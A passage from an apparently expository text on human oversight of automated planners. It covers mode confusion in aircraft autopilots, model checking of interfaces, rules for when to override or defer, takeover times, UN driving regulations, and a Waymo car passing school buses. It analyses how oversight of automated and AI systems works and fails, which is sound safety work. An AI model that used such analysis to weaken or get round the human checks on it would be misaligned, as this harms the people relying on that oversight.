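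By then, Airbus knew about the problem. Similar incidents had occurred in 1985, in altitude-hold mode, and in 1989, when a captain accidentally triggered the go-around levers near Helsinki. In June 1993 Airbus offered a software change that made the autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushed hard on the controls in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus recommended the change but did not make it mandatory. China Airlines planned to install it when its flight computers next needed repair, but none needed repair before the crash. The Commission concluded that the change would have kept the aircraft out of its dangerous condition. Overrides can also fail for reasons unrelated to modes, but here the override's effect depended on the mode.

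### A three-mode machine with a two-mode display

Designers can find some of these traps before building anything. They start with a state machine, which lists a system's modes and the events that switch it between them.

Suppose a solver like MISO's has three modes. In Cycling, it computes a new solution every five minutes. In On Request, it computes one only when somebody presses a Solve button. In Stopped, it computes nothing. An engineer's timer switch moves it between Cycling and On Request, and a power switch stops it. The operator's display has only two labels, ON and OFF.

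| Machine's mode | Display | Result of pressing Solve | Result of waiting five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | ON | New solution | New solution |
| On Request | ON | New solution | Old solution remains |
| Stopped | OFF | Nothing | Nothing |

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a test for finding mode-switch problems in a design. The designer describes how the machine behaves and how the operator would expect it to behave based on the manual and the display, then runs both descriptions through the same events. The design fails if the descriptions ever differ on something the operator needs to know. It also fails if the machine can make a relevant change that the description of the operator's expectations leaves out, or if that description includes a change the machine can't make.

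An operator who has learned only the two labels would expect a new solution every five minutes while the display shows ON. The test begins with the solver in Cycling, where that is true. The engineer turns off the timer, and the solver moves to On Request while the display still shows ON. Somebody presses Solve and gets a new solution, as the operator would expect. The design fails the test five minutes later, when the operator expects another solution and the solver doesn't produce one.

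Pressing Solve gives the same result in both ON modes, so it can't show that the timer is off. Similarly, the MISO analyst's successful manual runs showed that the software could solve the network, but not that it would run again by itself.

An operator who knew about all three modes would still see ON in two of them, and could tell those two apart only by knowing what the engineer had done or by waiting. Training therefore wouldn't fix this display. The designer has to add a third label or show the time of the next automatic run.

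A display can use one label for two internal modes as long as they respond in the same way to every event that matters to the operator. For example, if the solver could also cycle on a backup computer, and the operator had no reason to treat it differently, both cycling modes could share a label.

The A300-600 manual would have failed the same test. According to the manual, selecting a new vertical mode, such as a fixed rate of descent, disengaged go-around mode. The words "GO AROUND" also disappeared from the display, but part of the go-around function stayed active until the pilot selected a new lateral mode too. The Commission did not say that the Nagoya crew was misled in this way.

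### Searching every sequence by computer

A machine with three modes is easy to check by hand, but an autopilot has many more modes, and they interact. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, automated the comparison with a model checker, a program that explores every state a described system can reach and prints the sequence of events that led to any violation of a stated rule.

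Rushby's example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators of the DC-9 and MD-88. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the autopilot's altitude capture, a function that stops the climb at the right height. An armed function waits to take over until a condition is met.

Just after 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode for levelling off smoothly and disarmed the altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate, which took the autopilot out of that mode and left nothing to stop the climb. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." It had armed, but his adjustment had cancelled it. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign of the danger had been the letters "ALT" disappearing from a small window on the display.

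Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, one for its climb mode and one for whether capture was armed. He needed only one for the pilot's expectation that capture stays on until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot turns it off. The checker tested whether the pilot would expect a capture exactly when the autopilot was going to perform one. In 0.24 seconds, it found the same sequence that had surprised the captain.

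Leveson and Palmer had analysed the design by hand and proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its target altitude. Rushby then tried this repair, and the checker found another problem. If the pilot told the autopilot to hold the present altitude, capture would switch off although the pilot still expected it. When Rushby fixed that, the checker found a third problem. A pilot who pressed the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off would think that capture was cancelled, but the aircraft would level off anyway. After one more change, the checker found no errors.

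The final model had only seven states, yet a repair that looked right to experts had introduced a new surprise. Model checkers in other fields routinely handle tens of millions of states, so Rushby expected the method to work on larger designs. Tests with pilots are more realistic but cover only a small fraction of the possible sequences.

The result depends on the accuracy of the two descriptions. Rushby did not know whether the model matched the real MD-88 autopilot, and chose a plausible set of expectations instead of measuring what pilots believed. The method also doesn't account for how hard it is to remember the right rule or pay attention under pressure. In one version, Rushby's simulated pilot sometimes forgot whether capture was on, but looked at an indicator light before every action. The checker found that none of this pilot's actions would lead to a surprise. Real people often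 miss such indicators, as the Royal Majesty's officers did.

*Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking's exhaustive search with a simulation of pilots and automation acting over time. *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) looks for ambiguities in a specification, including places where the system would give the driver too little information about its internal state. It reports 23 mode changes for which the specification allowed more than one behaviour, and 52 that broke at least one of its rules for the interface. These are counts of possible design problems and don't show how often drivers would be confused.

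A check of this sort would probably have caught the go-around trap, because the same push had opposite effects in different modes. But once the incident near Helsinki had revealed the trap, Airbus needed to get a remedy into aircraft sooner.

### Design rules

The case for the following rules comes from accidents and design analysis, not from trials comparing accident rates with and without the rules.

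Designers should make the system announce every mode change and its cause. A change the operator has just commanded may need only a visible confirmation beside the control. A change the system makes by itself, or as a side effect, also needs a sound or spoken message. The Orly crew would have learned much more from "Speed limit exceeded, now climbing to 4,000 feet" than from a new abbreviation on a display.

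When an announcement becomes a nuisance, as the Airbus stabiliser warning did, making it more selective is better than removing it. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission recommended that Airbus consider an alert for a stabiliser that keeps moving for more than a certain time. At Nagoya, an alert with a five-second threshold would have started about 13 seconds before the stabiliser stopped near its limit. The Commission also wanted crews to call out mode changes and confirm them with each other.

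The display should show the active mode, any armed mode, and the condition that will activate the armed mode. An empty window is a poor warning because people rarely notice when something disappears. On the MD-88, the display could have changed from "climbing, will stop at 5,000 feet" to "climbing, no altitude limit". The display should also keep showing a mode until every part of it is off. If a command fails to change the mode, the system should report the failure and show which action will work.

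Maintenance modes need a time limit. When somebody suspends a planner's updates, the system should show who did it and when the suspension ends, and let that person extend it if the work takes longer. When the time runs out, a state estimator can resume automatically, because an unwanted calculation does little harm. A machine that could injure the person repairing it should instead sound an alarm and wait for someone to confirm that it is safe to restart.

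A one-hour limit, counted from the MISO analyst's last manual run at 13:07, would have restarted the estimator at 14:07, 33 minutes before anyone noticed that the timer was off. Staff can also guard against this mistake without new software by treating a repair as finished only after the system has completed a cycle by itself. The MISO analyst would have had to wait five minutes for that cycle before going to lunch.

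## Deciding whether to override, defer or ask for more information

Once an alarm or a missed forecast suggests that a planner's solution is stuck, the operator can override the planner, defer to it, or look for more evidence first. Any of these can be a mistake. The officers of the Royal Majesty deferred to a stuck solution until the ship ran aground. In 2002 an airline crew over southern Germany went against a correctly working collision-avoidance system and collided with another aircraft.

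### A rule for a single decision

An operator should override if following the planner has a higher expected cost than taking over:

chance that the solution is stuck × loss from following it > chance that the human action fails × loss if it fails + cost of switching

The cost of switching covers the delay, distraction and lost efficiency of a takeover that goes well.

Suppose 1% of solutions are stuck, and an alarm detects 95% of these but also sounds for 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 solutions, 100 are stuck, and the alarm sounds for 95 of them. It also sounds for 495 of the 9,900 that are not stuck, so only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct.

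Suppose that following a stuck solution causes a loss of 100, a failed human action also causes a loss of 100, the human action fails 10% of the time, and switching adds a loss of 5. After one alarm, the expected loss is 16 from following the planner and 10 + 5 = 15 from overriding it. The operator should override if the chance of a stuck solution is above 15%. Hardly anyone knows the underlying rate of stuck solutions precisely enough to settle such a marginal case. If the rate were 0.9% instead of 1%, the chance after an alarm would be 14.7% and the operator should defer.

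The chance that the human action fails is just as uncertain. It may rise when the planner is stuck, because whatever misled the planner can also mislead the person. When the Royal Majesty's second officer took over the steering, he still believed the false position. If the human action fails 30% of the time in such situations, the threshold rises to 35%, and one alarm is not nearly enough to reach it.

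A milder intervention can make the decision much easier. If slowing down removes the danger and the loss from doing so is only 2, the threshold falls to 2%, and a single alarm is more than enough reason to slow down.

### What a second check is worth

A second check that is as accurate as the alarm and independent of it usually settles a marginal case. Of the 590 cases in which the alarm sounds, the check also indicates a fault in 115, and about 90 of those faults are real. It finds no fault in the other 475, although the planner is stuck in about 5 of them.

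| Evidence | Chance that the solution is stuck | Choice with a 15% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 16% | Marginal |
| An alarm, then an independent check that finds a fault | 78% | Override |
| An alarm, then an independent check that finds nothing | 1% | Defer |
| An alarm, then a fault on a check that copies the alarm half the time | 26% | Override, with much less confidence |
| An alarm, then a fault on a check that always copies the alarm | 16% | Still marginal |

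A check might repeat the alarm's result because both use the same sensor. Someone who mistakes such a check for an independent one will think the chance of a stuck solution is 78% when it is between 16% and 26%.

An operator who overrides after every alarm incurs a loss of 15 each time. If the operator makes the independent check first, the loss is 15 in each of the 115 cases where it finds a fault and an expected 1 in each of the 475 where it doesn't, for an average of 3.7. Checking is therefore worthwhile if it adds a loss of less than about 11.

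Time pressure weakens the case for checking first, because a stuck solution may cause harm while the operator is still checking. With the losses above, the operator should still check first unless the chance that the result would come too late is above 87%. This threshold is high because most alarms are false and overriding incurs a large loss.

If following a stuck solution leads to a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the conclusion reverses. The loss from overriding at once is still 15, and the loss from checking first is 11 if there is no delay. But a 3% chance that checking makes the override too late is enough to cancel this advantage, so the operator should override at the first alarm.

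People also make more mistakes when they hurry. If hurrying doubles the human failure rate to 20%, the threshold in the original example rises to 25% and the operator should defer after one alarm. Whether time pressure favours overriding or deferring therefore depends on the losses and on how well the person performs in a rush.

### When people improve on a planner

Researchers have measured how often human overrides help, mostly with planners that were working normally.

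In many companies, a program forecasts demand for each product from past sales, and staff then adjust the forecast. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) used more than 60,000 forecasts to study whether these adjustments improve accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction. The project's earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives average errors for three manufacturers and a retailer.

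| Adjustment | Average error of the program's forecast | Average error after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% |

A minority of very bad adjustments raised the manufacturers' average error, since their median error fell slightly even for upward adjustments. The retailer's median error doubled.

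The staff often had information that the program lacked, such as plans for a promotion. A forecast based only on past sales can't account for a promotion that hasn't started. But people also adjust forecasts when they have no new information. Fildes and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which participants kept doing this even though a display showed that it was costing them money.

Small adjustments were less reliable than large ones. The retailer's smaller upward adjustments went in the right direction only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. Fildes and colleagues assume that people make small adjustments when they have weak information, and suggest leaving the forecast alone in those cases.

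In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha tested overrides at a car-parts retailer. An algorithm flagged products that stores should stop stocking, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of its choices. For a year, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), stores that followed the overrides made 5.77% less profit.

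For new products, however, the overrides raised profit by more than 23%. The algorithm had little sales history for these products. The buyers could learn which parts were selling by talking to the original manufacturers, who supply dealers with parts for cars under warranty. The overall loss came from mature and declining products, which made up most of the range and for which the algorithm had plenty of data.

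*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation.

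The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. If people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). If the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One group of researchers had used the same interface and the same quality of AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
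| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and their results varied widely, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular system today.

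A planner's better record comes from when it was updating, so these findings don't mean that an operator should always defer to it. Once its solution is stuck, the planner is by definition not using some relevant facts, and a person who knows one of them is in the same position as the buyers with a new product. Before overriding, an operator can therefore ask what they know that the planner isn't using. A radar range to the shore is a good answer if the planner relies on GPS, but a feeling that the plan looks odd is only a reason to check.

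### A wrong answer in Austin

A planner can also ask a person for more information, but the answer may be wrong. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), this happened in Austin, Texas, on the morning of January 12, 2026.

A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires. The car then sent a question to remote assistance, whose staff give information or advice to a car while it continues to drive itself. The question was "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved off,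 and there were no crashes.

The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause or explained the agent's answer. The agent presumably saw the scene through the car's own cameras, and so would have had no information the car lacked. A person may still interpret a picture better than software, but here the car's first response was correct and the agent's answer undid it.

Some invented figures show how much weight one such answer deserves. Suppose the car's own evidence gives a 90% chance that the signals are active, and agents answer correctly 95% of the time. After one "No", the chance that they are active is still 32%. A second "No" from an agent who judges the scene independently would reduce it to about 2%. Waiting for that second answer does little harm while the car is stopped, but driving on could kill a child. A "Yes" needs no confirmation, because it only keeps the car where it is.

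Waymo and its critics also had to decide whether to override the whole fleet. The company had updated its software in November 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. That month, the Austin school district asked it to stop operating during school-bus hours. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The company said there had been no collisions, that its performance had improved since the update, and that it was better than human drivers around school buses.

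Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, disputes this. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he roughly estimates that Waymo's rate of school-bus violations may be ten times that of human drivers. He also points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or avoided places where it knew buses would be. These partial overrides would have cost the company less than stopping service entirely.

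The decision rule favours such measures when a fault keeps recurring, because the chance of another failure is then well above the base rate. The violations did continue, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports one on March 25. In November 2026, the US road-safety regulator began examining whether Waymo's update had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. On January 12, at least, better recognition of buses would not have been enough, because the car had already stopped.

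### Two instructions over Überlingen

Airline pilots must climb or descend when the aircraft's collision-avoidance system directs them to, even if an air traffic controller has told them otherwise.

The system, known as TCAS, exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon they will be closest. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains that above 20,000 feet, TCAS alerts the crew to traffic when less than 48 seconds remain before the closest approach. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The designers assumed that pilots would respond within five seconds.

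On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic from two workstations about ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone line. He kept having to go to the other screen to handle an unexpected flight into a nearby airport, and he noticed the conflict late.

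| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev has already begun to descend, and the Boeing's crew follows its advisory |
| 29 | The controller tells the Tupolev again to descend, faster |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
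| 19 | The controller describes the Boeing as being to the Tupolev's right, though it is to the left |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The instructor in charge replied that the controller was guiding them down. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, thought that the controller's second instruction ended this discussion and strengthened the pilots' decision to descend. That instruction came from the same person with the same outdated picture, so it was not independent confirmation of the first. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised either crew.

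The pilots also had confusing instructions. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions and listed the response to an advisory as a recommendation. None of them had practised with TCAS in a simulator. The FAA concludes that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed their advisories.

A near-collision in Japan 17 months earlier had followed the same pattern. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed the controller and ignored a TCAS advisory to climb, while the other aircraft followed its own advisory to descend. The crews saw each other and swerved in time, but the manoeuvre seriously injured nine people on the 747.

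After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization strengthened its procedures, effective November 2003, to stress that pilots should follow a resolution advisory and never manoeuvre against it. This rule applies only in the last seconds before a possible collision. The ACAS II Bulletin (2016) states that pilots must keep obeying the controller after a traffic alert, and that only a resolution advisory authorises them to depart from a clearance.

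Many pilots still don't comply with TCAS advisories. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, analysed radar data covering nine million flight hours. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* reports that pilots followed only 38% of the advisories correctly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), says that pilots moved in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. Compliance was better 12 seconds after an advisory, but pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly. FlightGlobal notes that Eurocontrol could not directly determine from the study whether these responses reduced safety.

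In *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a separate survey of 3,800 pilots, respondents said they had not followed 15% of advisories. The main reason, in 45% of those cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. They had information that TCAS lacked, but it was incomplete, because a pilot can't see which advisory the other crew has received and may be looking at the wrong aircraft.

### Who should have the final say

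Giving people final authority makes sense because no designer can foresee every fact that will matter. A stuck planner may also report that everything is normal, so if it could block an override, nobody could correct it. A person can also answer for a decision in a way that a machine can't. Under the international rules of the air, the pilot in command remains responsible for taking whatever action will best prevent a collision, including a manoeuvre based on a TCAS advisory.

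The argument for machine authority is strongest when there is no time for a second check, the machine has newer information than the person, and several people's separate decisions could conflict. All three conditions were present over Überlingen. When two aircraft are on a collision course and each crew decides for itself, both may descend. In Austin the car had already stopped, so there was time to check again.

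But a machine that gets priority can still be badly designed. Engineers later changed TCAS to let it reverse its advisories in more situations, such as when one aircraft follows the other up or down. Airbus has developed a function that helps crews fly the advisories correctly, which improves compliance while leaving the pilot in control.

The policy scholar Ben Green makes a different objection to relying on human authority. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. Requiring a human overseer can then legitimise a flawed system. It reassures the public, lets an agency adopt software it might otherwise have to reject, and shifts the blame to front-line staff when something goes wrong.

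The Austin case shows why this matters outside government. On January 12, a remote agent's answer led the car to pass the bus, even though a company could cite its remote staff as a safeguard.

One reply is that imperfect oversight can still prevent a great deal of harm. In the driving-simulator experiment by Wang, He and colleagues, people took over in most of the silent failures counted, and without a driver the car would have failed every time. People are also useful when they have information the planner lacks, as the car-parts buyers did. Green's evidence about government decisions may not apply to a ship's officer who can look out of the window.

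These replies justify keeping a person in some roles, but they don't show that any particular person can do the job. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, then provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to approve the system. Agencies are the right ones to carry this burden of proof, because an override button is weak evidence that a system is safe until someone has shown that operators can detect a stuck solution and correct it in time.

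### Taking over from an AI agent, and handing back

The simple rule treats each decision separately, but an AI agent's mistakes may come in clusters because an error stays in the record the agent uses for its next step. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the output of that edit may mislead it further.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model this with a Hawkes process, in which every error temporarily raises the rate of further errors:

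current error rate = baseline rate + what remains of the effect of each past error

In two sets of records, one of coding sessions and one of 950 runs of multi-step tasks, models that included past errors predicted new errors better than models that didn't. The evidence from the coding sessions is thin because the test data included only 52 errors and the labels were provisional.

A recent error can change what an operator should do about an alarm. Suppose the error raises the chance of a stuck solution from 1% to 3%. One alarm then raises that chance to 37%, well above the 15% threshold, instead of to 16%. As time passes without another error, the chance before an alarm falls back toward 1%, and one alarm again raises it to only just above the threshold.

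Yan and colleagues then simulated a project that could switch between an autonomous AI and a human working with AI help. The human cost more but could reduce the spread of errors by checking. A learning program decided how urgently to switch and how much the human should check. It scored better than leaving either one in charge throughout (higher is better). When the AI started in control, the program scored −93.6, against −98.1 for the AI alone. When the human started, it scored −94.7, against −96.0 for the human alone.

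The best division of work depended heavily on the model's assumptions. When the AI started in control, the human was in charge 0.9% of the time if errors had half their normal tendency to cause more errors, 46.4% at the normal level, and 73.6% at one and a half times that level. Raising the human's fixed cost from 75% to 125% of its normal value cut the human's share of the time from 76.0% to 13.7%. A manager who doesn't know these quantities can't use the model to determine the right amount of supervision.

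A higher penalty for switching made the program more likely to leave control where it was, and it has the same effect in the simple rule. With the earlier figures, an operator should take over when the chance of a stuck solution exceeds 15%. Once the operator is in control, keeping it has an expected loss of 10, while returning it has a loss of 5 plus the expected loss from the planner, so the operator should hand back control only when the chance falls below 5%. Between 5% and 15%, whoever has control should keep it, which also prevents repeated switching when the evidence hovers around a single threshold.

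Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor sees each error promptly. This is a serious limitation for stuck solutions, which can go unnoticed for hours. The model also controls only the rate of switching, so a takeover happens after a random delay. At a rate of one switch every ten minutes, the wait averages ten minutes and has a 37% chance of being longer. Yan and colleagues therefore exclude emergencies, which may need an immediate override, from the model.

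## Handing control over in time

An operator who decides to override a planner still has to gain control before harm occurs. Taking over has five stages: noticing that it is necessary, reorienting to the situation, deciding what to do, acting, and stabilising the vehicle or process. The stages can overlap, but it is safer to plan as if they don't:

noticing + reorienting + deciding + acting + stabilising < time to harm

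### A ten-second warning

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) warns a driver who is reading that the lane is blocked 300 metres ahead, ten seconds away. The driver takes 1 second to notice the warning, 3 to look up and make sense of the road, 1.5 to decide to brake and 0.5 to reach the pedal. By then the car has covered 180 metres. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes another 90 metres, so the car stops 30 metres short of the obstacle. If the driver had needed one more second to make sense of the road, there would have been no margin left.

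Braking takes 6 seconds, so the whole takeover lasts 12 seconds. The driver still avoids the crash because the car takes longer to reach the point of impact as it slows. Distance is therefore a better measure than time when a takeover ends in braking.

A car often can't give ten seconds' warning. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that steer a car within its lane and control its speed without the driver's help. At 108 km/h, such a car must be able to detect objects at least 106 metres ahead, a distance it covers in 3.5 seconds. The driver in the example would hit a stationary obstacle before reaching the brake. The regulation therefore requires the car to stop by itself when its lane is blocked. A takeover request is more useful for limits the car can anticipate, such as a motorway exit.

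With some planners, people have far more time to take over. The Royal Majesty drifted off course for more than a day, but nearly all of that time passed before anyone noticed a problem.

### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the interval between a takeover request, or a critical event on the road, and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The studies' 520 average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

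Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, which gives the best evidence of cause and effect.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free, compared with no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Having more time available before the hazard or system limit | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
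| Receiving a takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Having eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Receiving a sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only (few studies) | 1.41 seconds faster |

*Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, sorts secondary tasks by their visual, auditory, motor and mental demands. In a model that accounted for other differences between studies, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer to take over when the task was visual or involved a handheld device. The other three kinds of demand made no significant difference.

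Drivers took over after 2.25 seconds on average in very urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones. This may be because drivers wait when they have time, and probably not because danger makes them more capable. In one experiment, drivers given a 60-second countdown took over after 19.8 seconds on average. A fast average from an emergency therefore doesn't show how long a driver needs for a good takeover. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review of eleven studies in which drivers with more time took over more slowly but better. According to that review, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, 10 seconds is adequate.

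Average takeover times also don't show how slow the slowest drivers are, as Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5. About 4% of drivers would then take longer than 6 seconds, and about 1 in 370 would take longer than 10. In a fleet that issued 10,000 takeover requests a day, about 27 responses a day would take longer than 10 seconds.

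Real drivers may be even slower. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and participants taking over for the second time in an experiment had an advantage that a driver facing the first request in months lacks.

The studies most relevant to stuck solutions are those without a takeover request, but they supplied only 34 of the 520 averages. Their mean takeover time was 2.40 seconds, slightly shorter than with a request. But direct comparisons favour a request, and studies without one more often used partial automation, in which drivers are supposed to be watching the road. Average takeover times also exclude drivers who never take over, as some didn't in the newer silent-failure experiment by Wang, He and colleagues.

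### Hands on the wheel

A driver can grab the steering wheel in a second without knowing what is in the next lane. Takeover time ends at the driver's first input, so it doesn't measure how well the driver controls the car afterwards. A handover test should also record how far the car swerves, how hard it brakes, how close it comes to other vehicles and how long the steering takes to settle.

The Royal Majesty's second officer switched to manual steering without first reorienting. Reorienting is particularly hard after a planner stops updating, because the operator may have been relying on the planner's display to understand the situation.

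Regulation 157 partly allows for this. During a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel is not enough to switch the system off. The system must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example because their gaze is mainly on the road or they are checking the mirrors. This is better evidence than hands on the wheel alone, but a driver can look straight at the road and still not understand why they need to take over.

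The regulation also allows the car to keep correcting the steering after the system switches off, gradually reducing its help so that the driver gets used to steering again. The car must not switch automatically to another function that continuously steers or controls the speed, which would leave the driver unsure who was driving.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The regulation applies to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The maximum speed is 130 km/h, or 60 km/h if the car can't change lanes during its fallback manoeuvre. Drivers may do other things while the system is on, but they must remain available to take over. The car must have detected at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds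 it issues a takeover request. It also issues a request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

| Time since the request began | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Show a visual signal and add a sound or vibration; suspend any video or other activity on its built-in screens; keep driving |
| By 4 seconds | Make the warning stronger and include a vibration or similar physical signal, unless the car is stationary |
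| 10 seconds or later | If the driver has not taken over, begin the fallback manoeuvre, with hazard lights on and braking that normally stays within 4 metres per second squared |
| After stopping | Switch the system off and stay put until somebody drives the car manually |

The car can begin the fallback manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure. It stops in its lane or, if it can change lanes safely, somewhere with less risk, such as the hard shoulder.

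For a planned event such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. At a steady 30 metres per second, the car covers 300 metres in the ten seconds it waits for the driver, and another 113 while braking at 4 metres per second squared. It must therefore issue the request at least 413 metres before the exit, unless it slows down while waiting. The regulation sets no such distance for unplanned events, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, but requires the car to issue the request as soon as it detects them.

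Drivers can normally override the system by steering or braking, but the car may reduce or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This protects against a panicked swerve, but it could also block a correct override if the car's model of the road is wrong.

These requirements come from a version of the regulation that took effect in January 2023. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation and further amendments up to January 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) describes one set of amendments, which restricts lane changes and revises the wording on the system's status after an engine restart. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a vote is due in March 2027 on another set of amendments, which covers using the system across several territories.

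### The newer UN rules

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted broader rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum passed identical rules under two treaties, as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expect them to take effect in January 2027.

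Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts, explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including Japan and the EU countries. A Global Technical Regulation is a template that the United States, China and Canada would each have to write into their own law.

The new rules also cover cars that still need a driver to take over. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, the car must check that the driver is ready before handing over control, and must bring itself to a safe state if the driver does not respond. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) records that negotiators changed the fallback requirements shortly before adoption. Manufacturers should therefore check earlier summaries against the final text.

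The rules require manufacturers to present a safety case rather than pass fixed tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Assessors can therefore ask how a car would detect that its own solution had stopped updating. A test that begins with a takeover request can't show this, because it starts from the point where the car has already recognised the problem.

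### When the planner doesn't ask

Regulation 157 requires a car to recognise every situation in which it must return control to the driver. A planner that has stopped updating may be unable to do this, because it calculates whether it needs help from the same wrong estimate it uses to drive. Handover time then includes the delay before something else triggers the request.

Many designs trigger a takeover request when the planner's uncertainty rises above a limit. This can work in thickening fog or on a road with fading lane markings, where the planner's confidence falls as conditions get worse. It fails when the planner is confident but wrong, as the Rosco Poplar's GPS unit was.

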